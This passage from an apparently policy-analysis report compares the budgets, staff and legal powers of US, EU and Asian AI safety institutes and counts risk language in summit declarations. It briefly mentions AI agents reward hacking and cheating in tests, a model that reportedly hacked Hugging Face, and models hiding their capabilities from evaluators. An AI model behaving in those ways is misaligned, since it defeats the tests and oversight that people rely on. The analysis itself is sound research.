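The budget request would expand the centre while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14 per cent, to $729.2 million, and the agency's total, excluding local projects sponsored by members of Congress, by 28 per cent. The government had therefore probably not lost interest in testing AI. However, its stated reasons for the increase were American dominance over foreign competitors, tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and analysis of Chinese models. As with Britain's extra £120 million, security officials could have wanted the same things, so the request is poor evidence that catastrophic-risk experts had persuaded anyone.

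The House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed a smaller sum, up to $15 million, and told NIST to use part of it for grants on AI chip security and ways to verify the chips' location. The committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May and sent it to the full House two days later as *H.R. 8845*.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, as a committee draft still awaiting amendment and a vote. The committee's summary allots $1.1 billion to NIST and lists AI among the fields NIST should support, but gives no separate figure for the centre. A stopgap law funds agencies until 11 December 2026, and Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* describes the final amounts as unsettled. Stopgap laws generally continue the previous year's rate of spending, which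 for the centre is about $10 million.

| Fiscal year | President's request | What Congress provided | Technology Modernization Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | None, as the institute did not exist when the request went in | Up to $10m | None |
| 2025 | $47.7m more for all NIST's AI work | $10m, with NIST held at its 2024 level | About $5m |
| 2026 | No programme increases at NIST | Up to $10m, within at least $55m for AI at NIST | About $5m |
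| 2027 | $28m for the centre ($27m according to the Institute for Progress) | Undecided; House committee proposed up to $15m | None expected |

The last column matters for 2027 because, if Congress repeats the $10 million, the centre's total resources will fall from about $15 million to $10 million as the loan runs out. That drop of a third would meet the test for a collapse, even if nobody had decided to cut the centre. The House committee's $15 million is 50 per cent more than the current $10 million, but the increase would only replace the loan, and the chip grants would take some of the $15 million. Only something close to the president's request would let the centre grow much.

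### What the centre's tasks would cost

The Institute for Progress estimated how much money the centre needs. It took the centre's tasks from commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2025 announcement renaming the centre and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. It sorted these tasks into four groups and estimated how many people each group would need, after talking to organisations that test AI models and looking at staffing in bodies such as AISI.

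The Institute then estimated the yearly cost per employee. It multiplied a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST, which gives about $350,000. Dividing each group's cost by that figure shows roughly how many people the estimate assumes.

| Group of tasks | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
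| Bring experts on advanced AI into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop tests and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
| Monitor AI progress and run the tests | $13.7m | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total | $52.0m | 149 |

The Institute added managers and support staff to this total, at one for every six to ten technical employees, and 10 per cent for other overheads. It then added 10 per cent for outside contracts and grants and 8 per cent for computing. These rates raise the $52.0 million to between $74 million and $79 million. The published total is $84 million, so the full model probably includes leadership or other costs beyond those the stated ratios cover.

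The $84 million would pay for what the Institute calls an "equipped" centre, which could carry out every task. A "limited" version, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but would have little capacity to work with the intelligence agencies or help companies protect their models from theft. The president's request for 2027 would pay for roughly this smaller version. The Institute notes that officials drew up the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which it says marked a large advance in autonomous cyberattacks.

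The Institute acknowledges that assuming a single salary overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior scientists. Its allowance of 8 per cent for computing may also be too low, because testing AI agents on long tasks takes many runs, and evaluators have to try several set-ups to find out what a model can do.

The estimate also shows that the administration had in mind a centre mainly for tests and standards, which would receive most of the $52.0 million. Tests and standards are useful to people with many different worries about AI, and to people whose main interest is selling it. Work with outside researchers on interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) and on control, the subjects closest to the fear of losing control of AI, falls within the first group, which accounts for only 7 per cent of the total.

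### Staff and directors

The centre does not publish its headcount, but the cost per employee suggests its possible size. At $350,000 each, $10 million would pay for 28 people and nothing else. After the Institute's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing, it would pay for about 22. With the loan, the equivalent figure is about 33. The real number could be higher if many employees earn less than the top federal salary, or if other agencies lend staff without charge. NIST can also move some of its general research money to the centre, and the Commerce Department has a reserve fund for one-off expenses, so the centre could grow or shrink without a change in its appropriation.

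The limited evidence from 2026 suggests that the centre was not growing. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September, describes six small teams: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships. None was hiring, and the only opening was a research associateship with the applied systems team, through a National Academies programme. A hiring freeze at the end of a fiscal year may mean little when the next budget is uncertain, but two months earlier Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, had told the House science committee that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He said that the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies, and that he wanted to attract them for limited "tours of duty".

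Turnover at the top is easier to establish. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that the centre hired a director in April 2026 who lost the job within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. The story mentions other departures but doesn't give a number.

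Prospective recruits would have noticed the instability, and it may have kept experts away as much as low pay did. It is also the strongest American evidence for the decline account's prediction that staffing would fall in 2025, although most of this evidence comes from 2026. No headcount is available for any year, so the size of the loss is unknown.

### From safety to "super intelligence"

Congress provided up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute in 2024 and up to $10 million for CAISI in 2026. Between those two decisions the president, the centre's director, its name and its official purpose all changed. The amount stayed the same partly because Congress tends to repeat the previous year's figure when it cannot agree. The sum is also tiny by federal standards, at little more than 1 per cent of the funding for NIST's laboratory programmes, so neither party had much to gain by fighting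 over it. The effect of the 2024 election on the centre appears in its mandate rather than its budget.

Under Biden the institute signed agreements with leading AI companies to test their models, and NIST assembled a consortium of nearly 300 organisations to develop guidelines. When Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, he redirected it towards national security and developments abroad, according to the Institute for Progress. A month later, the AI Action Plan gave the centre seventeen tasks in areas such as measurement, voluntary standards, security research and the analysis of global competition. The plan does not legally bind agencies.

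By March 2026 the centre had five areas of focus, according to slides for NIST's advisory committee (NIST, 2026): spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, deploying AI securely and protecting American AI from adversaries. Only the last two concern dangers, and NIST did not mention loss of control in any of the five.

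The centre's third name could mislead anyone who measures influence by counting words. Catastrophic-risk experts have long used "superintelligence" for machines that far exceed human ability, and many regard such machines as the main source of the danger. Trump, however, uses "super intelligence" as a general term for AI. The name therefore reflects his vocabulary and is not evidence either way about whether the centre has taken up the experts' concerns.

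Its tasks seem to have changed little with the new name. *Careers at CAISSI* still refers to the seventeen tasks from 2025 and calls them "as important as ever". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the centre's testing towards "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. The centre must also look for hidden weaknesses in rival countries' systems and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. That last duty puts it in opposition to some laws that catastrophic-risk experts want.

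The centre's technical work still overlaps with that of catastrophic-risk experts. Its agent security team studies reward hacking, in which an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. Another team tests companies' models before release. The centre's website has featured an article on AI agents that cheat in tests. An expert who worries about loss of control would consider all of this worthwhile, whatever the official reason for it.

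Mandates support the decline account more strongly in the United States than in Britain. Peter Kyle kept loss of control among AISI's concerns when he renamed it, whereas the American lists leave it out. Lutnick also narrowed the range of risks the centre studies and gave it a good deal of extra work on trade and competition without more money, but he kept the centre open and let it continue testing for dangerous capabilities.

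### Bills for a statute and more money

Like AISI, the US centre has no statute. Two bills introduced in 2026 would give it one.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026) in the House of Representatives in April. It would establish the centre in law under the name CAISI and authorise $10 million for fiscal 2027, no more than the centre already received. The bill would restore the word "safety" to the centre's purposes, alongside reliability, robustness, resilience and security. But it would give the centre no power to enforce anything or to make companies share data. If companies volunteered information, no government agency could use it to regulate them. The section on the centre would expire after six years.

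In June the House science committee unanimously approved H.R. 9363, a bipartisan bill from the California Republican Jay Obernolte (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032 and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. This would be the centre's fourth name and would bring back the initials CAISI.

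Obernolte thought $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He also proposed removing a cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments, saying nobody yet knew the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want a dispute over money to endanger the bill.

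In July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, Obernolte told Kratsios that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". FedScoop reports that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, had also been ready to vote for the larger sum. Obernolte's figure is ten times what the centre receives and fairly close to the Institute for Progress's $84 million.

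In May, though, House appropriators had offered at most $15 million in actual funding, less than even the lower figure in Obernolte's bill. Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan have also drafted a broader bill that would put the centre into law and set safety provisions for the most advanced models, but would override many state AI laws. If it passed, a count of federal mandates would rise even though some existing binding rules would disappear.

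### Unpublished tests and an informal line to the White House

In August 2026 members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The centre's website features an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so it was publishing until at least mid-June. The centre had still not resumed publication when the Associated Press reported on it on 8 November, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about the halt.

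Testing may have continued despite the silence. At the end of September, *Careers at CAISSI* still described working with companies on unreleased models and producing reports and memos for government. Officials can act on a confidential report just as well as on a public one, but outside scientists can no longer check the centre's methods, and the public cannot compare its findings with what companies say about their own models. This matters more because Trump asked the leading companies in September to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them.

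Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre had a recent, informal connection to the White House and that its officials had been asked to report to one of the president's offices. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Officially, the centre reports to the director of NIST, who is currently also its acting head. Unlike AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, which the government announced, the White House arrangement appears in no official mandate, so a study that relied on mandates would miss it.

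Critics fear that the White House could alter or play down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped the work would stay with nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Both could be right, in which case the centre would have a larger budget but less independence.

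## Legal mandates and small institutes in the EU, Asia, Canada and Australia

The European Union's AI Office has legal powers under the AI Act, whereas Britain's institute and the US centre have no statute. The office can demand documents from AI companies, test their models and take steps that can lead to fines. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The Commission can reorganise the office, much as Andy Burnham moved AISI, but it cannot drop the tasks the act assigns. Only the European Parliament and the Council, where member governments vote, can amend the act.

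The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the EU amended it in July 2026. This makes it a good test of the decline account's prediction about mandates, that legislatures would add no new powers and would weaken or delay existing ones.

### How the AI Office can use its powers

Part of the act covers general-purpose AI models, roughly what the British government called foundation models in 2023. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address "systemic risks". As examples, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, manipulation of people, loss of control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. NIST, by contrast,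 left loss of control out of the US centre's areas of focus.

These duties are broad, so what they require in practice depends heavily on the code of practice that spells them out. The Commission published the code in July 2025, five months after the Paris summit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and has often warned that AI could cause human extinction, was one of the independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter. Few other cases connect a named catastrophic-risk expert so directly to rules backed by law.

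In the European Commission's published text of the act, *Article 91* lets the Commission request the documentation that providers have to keep and any other information it needs to judge compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model, after consulting a board of member-state representatives, either because that information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission may request access to the model through an API, the interface that lets outside software use it, or by other means, including the source code. It may also appoint independent experts to do the testing.

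If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, Article 93 of the act allows the Commission to request measures to reduce it. The Commission can also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores these requests risks a fine. Article 101 caps the fine at 3 per cent of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the cap for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The AI Office investigates, and the Commission imposes any fine. Before imposing one, the Commission must hear the company's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

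The act also gives outside experts a formal way to start this process. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, which is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. In Löblová's account of expert influence, experts have to gain access to decision-makers themselves, whereas the act gives the panel that access by law. Panel members need not share the catastrophic-risk experts' views, though, and the panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began.

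### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The companies' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the powers to enforce them began a year later, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. During that year the EU depended on companies' goodwill, as Britain still does. This gap drew attention in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about cyberattacks. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, replied that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. Anthropic had meanwhile offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos.

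By then the EU was already amending the act. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed simplifying it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which it expected to save businesses and public authorities €297 million to €433 million. The final version, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026. The law firm Cooley notes that it took effect on 27 July, six days before the enforcement powers were due to begin.

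| Provisions | What they do | Apply from | Effect of the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 | Set the duties of model providers, including duties on systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Date unchanged |
| Article 91 | Power to request documents and information | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Article 92 | Power to evaluate models | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Article 93 | Power to request safety measures, withdrawal or recall | 2 August 2026 | None |
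| Article 101 | Fines on model providers | 2 August 2026 | None |
| Articles 75 to 75d | Supervision of certain AI systems, with inspections and penalties | 2 August 2026 | Wider scope and new powers |
| High-risk uses listed in the act | Safeguards for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | Delayed by 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Safeguards for AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Delayed by 12 months |

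The delays affect people who worry about discrimination, unfair decisions and unsafe products. The amendments did not change the rules on dangerous models, and they strengthened the office that enforces them. The office alone now supervises many AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. When supervising these systems, its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order the company to give them access to its systems and keep data. If a company refuses to co-operate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover.

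These inspection powers apply to AI systems, meaning the finished products, while Articles 91 to 93 apply to the underlying models. The distinction matters less in practice because the leading chatbots run on their makers' own models.

The decline account's prediction about mandates therefore fails for the risks catastrophic-risk experts care about most, although it holds for other risks. When Britain renamed AISI, Peter Kyle likewise kept loss of control within its remit and moved bias elsewhere. The timing also counts against the account, because the Commission's proposal to expand the AI Office came in November 2025, when the experts' influence had supposedly collapsed.

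The model rules may have escaped the delay for reasons other than the experts' influence. EU legislators said they delayed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, a problem that affected the model rules much less. Commercial interest could also explain the choice. The high-risk rules apply to a great many European businesses, while the rules on the most advanced models apply to a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese. A government that wanted to help its own industry would have delayed the high-risk rules, whatever it thought about loss of control.

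The AI Office was quick to use its powers. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Staff and money in Brussels

When the Commission announced the office's structure in May 2024, it planned for 140 staff and still had to recruit about 80 of them (Kroet, 2024). The other 60 or so presumably came from the existing AI unit that was becoming the new office. A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* put the team at more than 100. By the time Virkkunen answered Müller in 2026, the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office more than doubled in two years, whereas the decline account predicts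 that staff would leave during 2025.

Published staff figures differ slightly. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page still gives the total as "more than 125", which is probably out of date even though the page mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported 36 people in the safety unit, which evaluates models. That is fewer than Virkkunen's figure. Some staff may have left, or the two counts may treat temporary staff differently. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the safety and regulation units together. On any of these figures, the safety unit makes up between a quarter and a third of the office. The other units work on subjects such as robotics, health and encouraging companies to adopt AI.

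Even the 36 to 40 people in the safety unit are not all catastrophic-risk specialists. Virkkunen said most of them have technical backgrounds, "particularly in cybersecurity". That expertise is useful for judging whether a model can break into a power station's network, but less so for judging whether it might resist human control.

Recruitment at the AI Office has been slow. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison of the early institutes by the European think tank CFG, found that the office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a chief scientist more than 104 days after its launch. The US institute had hired Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, as head of AI safety by its 74th day. In 2025 Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counted more than 125 staff and reported a plan to add 35 by the end of the year. That would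 have made about 160, so the office probably missed its target. It did attract some specialists, including Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, who was the safety unit's first employee. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, became lead scientific adviser around July 2026, two years after the launch.

The office's budget is harder to establish than its staffing. CFG reports initial funding of €46.5 million, which the Commission took from existing budgets. That money was for setting up an office that also promotes AI, so it is not comparable to AISI's £66 million a year. No annual figure is available for the whole office or for the safety unit alone.

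In its 2025 proposal, the Commission estimated that the office's new supervisory tasks would need 53 full-time equivalents and cost €4.1 million in 2026 and €7.7 million in 2027. The office could fill 15 of these posts by moving existing staff. The 2027 figure includes €4.86 million for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts, or about €101,000 each, and €940,000 for five permanent officials, or €188,000 each. At those rates, employing 40 people in the safety unit would cost between €4 million and €7.5 million a year, excluding computing and outside contractors.

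All of this was existing EU money, most of which the Commission planned to move from other parts of the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's fund for digital technology. The AI Office's budget would therefore show an increase even though the EU's total spending on AI might not change.

In July 2026, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These are probably the remaining 38 posts in the proposal, since the number is the same. If so, the Commission justified them by the need to supervise chatbots, platforms and other AI systems, and it would be a mistake to count all 38 as additions to the work on catastrophic risk. They may also overlap with the 40 or so posts that Politis expects in 2027.

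The amended act requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but it sets no amount and does not change the annual budget process. The preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Commission's plan had relied mainly on contract staff, with only five permanent officials among the 53. Neither AISI nor the US centre has a legal guarantee of funding, but a court would struggle to determine how many staff the EU's duty requires.

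### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act passed in December 2024 and took effect on 22 January 2026. Under the act, the science minister "may" operate a safety institute, whose listed tasks include risk analysis, research on evaluation methods and international co-operation. The institute had already opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded laboratory, with plans for about 30 staff. No reliable figure for its annual budget is available.

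The word "may" weakens the statute's protection. A minister who lost interest could stop running the institute without asking the National Assembly to change the law. The European Commission cannot drop the AI Office's tasks in the same way.

South Korea also separates its institute from the enforcement powers, which belong to the science ministry. Developers of systems trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing must assess and reduce the risks and report to the ministry. Officials can investigate suspected breaches and order companies to stop or correct them. The maximum fine is only 30 million won (less than €20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. Such a fine is too small to matter much to a large AI company, so the law depends mainly on orders and on companies' concern for their reputation.

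Japan's institute opened in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. CFG describes its work as designing evaluations, researching possible standards and co-ordinating with other countries. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 does not mention the institute. The act created a strategic headquarters under the prime minister, requires the government to write a national AI plan, and calls on companies to co-operate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give advice, but the act contains no penalties.

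CFG listed the Japanese institute's funding as "unclear", and no reliable current headcount is available. The host agency's own statute protects the agency but would not stop a government from closing the institute inside it.

A count of AI laws would give South Korea and Japan one each, but only the Korean law provides for a safety institute, and neither law gives its country's institute power over companies. The dates also complicate the claim that experts' influence has declined. Japan passed its act three months after the Paris summit, but mainly to promote AI, so the act is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe. South Korea's act took effect in 2026, but legislators had voted for it before the supposed collapse.

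### Five smaller institutes

Canada, Singapore, Australia, France and India have institutes without a statute. A blank cell in the table means that no reliable figure is available, as is the case for staff numbers at all five institutes.

| Country | Founded | Annual money | Staff | Legal basis | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | November 2024 | C$10m on average | | Government decision | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
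| Singapore | June 2022; became the national AI safety institute in 2024 | | | Government designation of an existing centre | Testing, safer model design and ways to trace AI-generated content |
| Australia | Announced in November 2025 | | | Government decision | Testing models and advising government on risks |
| France | January 2025 | | | Government decision linking existing bodies | Co-ordinating the evaluation of models |
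| India | January 2025 | | | Part of a government programme, the IndiaAI Mission | Research through a network of universities and other partners |

Canada's figure is the only annual one, and it is an average of the C$50 million over five years that the government promised in its 2024 budget. CFG called this "comparatively modest, but stable", though the stability is in cash terms. If the money is spent evenly and prices rise 3 per cent a year, the final year's C$10 million will buy about 11 per cent less than the first year's. Canada had also been working on a binding AI law, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

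Singapore's centre received a set-up grant of S$50 million in 2022, before ChatGPT and the events of 2023, so the grant is not evidence that catastrophic-risk experts had persuaded anyone. The centre's official role changed in 2024. CFG noted that Singapore, building on work begun in 2019, had already tested a leading model for weaknesses while the EU was still getting started. Giving an existing centre a new official role can therefore lead to real testing that would not show up in a count of new money.

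Australia committed A$29.9 million to its institute, but converting that total to an annual figure requires knowing how many years it covers. The December 2025 national AI plan that included the money also moved away from an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI. A single score for "commitment to AI safety" would hide the fact that Australia gained an institute just as it gave up on a broad statute.

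In France, the founding date depends on which body counts as the institute. CFG listed an evaluation centre that Inria (the national computer science institute) and the national metrology laboratory had started in July 2024. In January 2025 the government announced INESIA, which brings those two organisations together with the national cybersecurity agency and a team of government data scientists. INESIA is not a separate legal entity. Its members' staff do its work, and their salaries appear in the members' own budgets, so an outsider cannot tell how much France spends on it. The same is true of India, which uses a similar network.

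### China's network of institutions

In February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit, a group of Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a think tank under the industry ministry. Andrew Yao, one of the senior scientists associated with it, won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and has publicly warned about catastrophic risks from AI.

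The association has no single budget or staff to count. Adding up its members' budgets would include all of Tsinghua University's, which also covers subjects such as architecture and law. Counting only money for AI safety would require each member to separate that work from its other research, but a laboratory that trains large models may use the same people and computers for both. Even a reliable total would not show whether the state had chosen to fund AI safety or scientists had paid for it from general research grants.

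The legal powers belong to other bodies. Since August 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has required many companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering generative AI to the public. This gives the Chinese state more control over the release of AI products than the British or American government has. But political content is a major focus of the assessments, so a researcher who scored countries by the strength of their mandates would rank China highly for rules whose main purpose has little to do with mass casualties or loss of control.

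Three of the four indicators therefore fail for China. Nobody can isolate the budget or the staff, and the mandates measure something other than experts' influence. That leaves official language and evidence that is harder to count, such as which scientists brief the leadership and whether technical standards mention loss of control.

### How many institutes opened after the Paris summit

Few governments founded institutes after February 2025, as would be expected if governments in general had lost interest that year. Of the eleven bodies discussed so far, including those in Britain and the United States, nine existed or had been announced before the Paris summit opened that February. China's association appeared at about the same time, and only Australia's institute clearly came later.

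However, the number of new institutes would have fallen anyway, because most governments with a strong interest in advanced AI had one by February 2025 and a country rarely founds a second. Decisions about existing bodies are more informative. After the summit, the Commission proposed more staff and powers for the AI Office, and Britain planned four more years of funding for AISI.

Governments also have different motives for founding an institute. France and India announced theirs within two days of each other at the end of January 2025. France was about to host the Paris summit, and India co-chaired it and hosted the next one. A host government has a diplomatic reason to found an institute, whether or not its ministers fear a catastrophe. Similarly, some of the institutes that opened in 2024 may have opened more because of the Seoul summit that May, where governments agreed to build an international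 network of institutes, than because of any national debate about risk.

### Powers without specialists, and specialists without powers

A legal mandate shows what a body is allowed to do, but not whether its staff know how to do it. The AI Office can demand a model's source code, but its staff must then decide which tests to run and whether the model is hiding what it can do. It has about 40 people for this work, at most a few of whom may specialise in loss of control, and Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the office as a whole. AISI has more than 100 technical staff but no power to compel companies to respond to its requests.

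Experts have limited influence when a regulator has no specialists or an institute has no powers. Such a regulator may accept a company's own safety tests because it cannot tell good ones from bad. Such an institute may find a serious danger and then have to persuade the company or a minister to act. The Korean institute has a basis in law but few staff and no power over companies, so counting statutes alone would rank it above AISI, although it can probably do much less.

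CFG argued in 2024 that the AI Office might be the wrong place for a safety institute's work. Companies may not speak freely to researchers whose colleagues can fine them, and an office with so many legal duties may neglect open-ended research. CFG suggested leaving risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. But separating risk assessment from enforcement would make the scientists dependent on companies' consent, as in Britain, unless they could use the regulator's powers.

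The AI Act partly addresses this by letting the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, with access under Article 92. The size of the safety unit therefore understates what the office can do, just as AISI's headcount leaves out the researchers it funds elsewhere. How much it understates this depends on how often the Commission uses such experts and on whether enough of them have no ties to the companies.

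Mandates also change more slowly than expertise. Hiring a specialist takes months, but the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before general-purpose models had become a political issue, and could not enforce its rules on those models until August 2026. Powers that begin in 2026 may therefore reflect what experts and others persuaded legislators of in 2023, rather than who had influence in 2025.

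The 2026 amendments are more recent evidence. European legislators delayed parts of the act but left the rules on dangerous models in place. The amendments went from proposal to law in only eight months, so legislators could have weakened or postponed those rules had they wanted to.

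## Risk language in summit declarations and official speeches

The decline account rests mostly on official language, usually a few striking quotations, so a systematic count is a useful check on it.

### How to measure risk language

A researcher first chooses texts by a fixed rule, such as every leaders' declaration from the global AI summits, to avoid picking only those that fit the argument. The researcher then lists the words to count and calculates how often each appears per 1,000 words, so that texts of different lengths can be compared. For example, 12 uses of "safety" in 1,135 words is a rate of 10.6 per 1,000.

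Next, coders read each use of a term in its sentence and record whether it refers to catastrophic risk, refers to another risk, denies or dismisses the danger, or names no danger, as in the title "AI Safety Summit". At least two people should code the same passages separately, to show how far the results depend on one reader's judgement. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two coders agree on 80 per cent of passages and chance alone would produce 50 per cent, kappa is 0.6.

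A speech by the US vice-president, J. D. Vance, at the Paris summit in February 2025 shows why word counts need human coding. "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," he said, adding that he had come to talk about opportunity (transcript in Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* also quotes his remark that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Later he questioned the motives of large companies that ask for safety regulations. He used "safety" at least three times in 2,364 words, or 1.3 times per 1,000. All three uses would register as concern about safety in a simple word count, but a human coder would mark them as dismissals.

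The code for denial should distinguish between rejecting catastrophic risks and declining to discuss them. Vance declined to discuss safety and attacked regulation, but in these remarks he did not say that advanced AI was harmless. Transformer's *Leaked* reported that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, called catastrophic risks "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them.

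A study of company reports shows how much a word search can exaggerate the attention a text gives to risk. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) searched 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain for AI terms and used a language model to classify the passages they found. In 2025, 41.2 per cent of the reports mentioned AI as a risk, but only 4.3 per cent contained risk disclosures rated as substantive, with a specific mechanism and concrete controls.

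Jaworski and Sutton checked the model against 474 passages that a person had labelled. It found 97 per cent of the passages about risk, and 82 per cent of the passages it marked as risk were about risk. It did much worse at sorting risks into ten categories, where its labels had an average overlap of only 0.33 with the human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Separating catastrophic risks from other risks also means sorting risks by type, so researchers who use software for this should check its labels.

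For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces that mentioned AI and found 318, but only 74 were really about it. Three academics from different disciplines then divided the pieces among themselves and labelled each as containing no risk, a short-term risk or a long-term risk. Long-term risks included threats to humanity's existence. The team had also tried a language model but found its risk labels unreliable. Because the academics divided the work, the study cannot show how often they would have agreed.

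### The four summit declarations

The counts below cover the body text of the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), the Paris statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) and the New Delhi declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026). They exclude titles, headings and lists of signatories. Counts of "risk" include "risks" and "risk-based", but counts of "safety" do not include "safe". Lengths are approximate, and figures in brackets are uses per 1,000 words.

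| Summit | Words | "Safety" | "Risk" | "Catastrophic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 18 (15.9) | 1 (0.9) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 680 | 8 (11.8) | 4 (5.9) | 0 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 800 | 4 (5.0) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The summit texts fit the decline account well. The word "catastrophic" disappeared after Bletchley, and the New Delhi text contains neither "safety" nor "risk". Counting "safe" along with "safety" would raise the safety scores of the first three texts but would not change the order of the four.

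The decline began earlier than most accounts suggest. "Risk" became 63 per cent less frequent between Bletchley and Seoul, while Biden and Sunak were still in office and almost six months before Trump's election. "Safety" became slightly more frequent at Seoul, but its meaning had changed, and none of its eight uses describes a danger. Three are in the names of a summit or a document, and one refers to safety institutes. Three more are in the phrase "AI safety, innovation and inclusivity", which makes safety one of three goals. The last refers to safety research.

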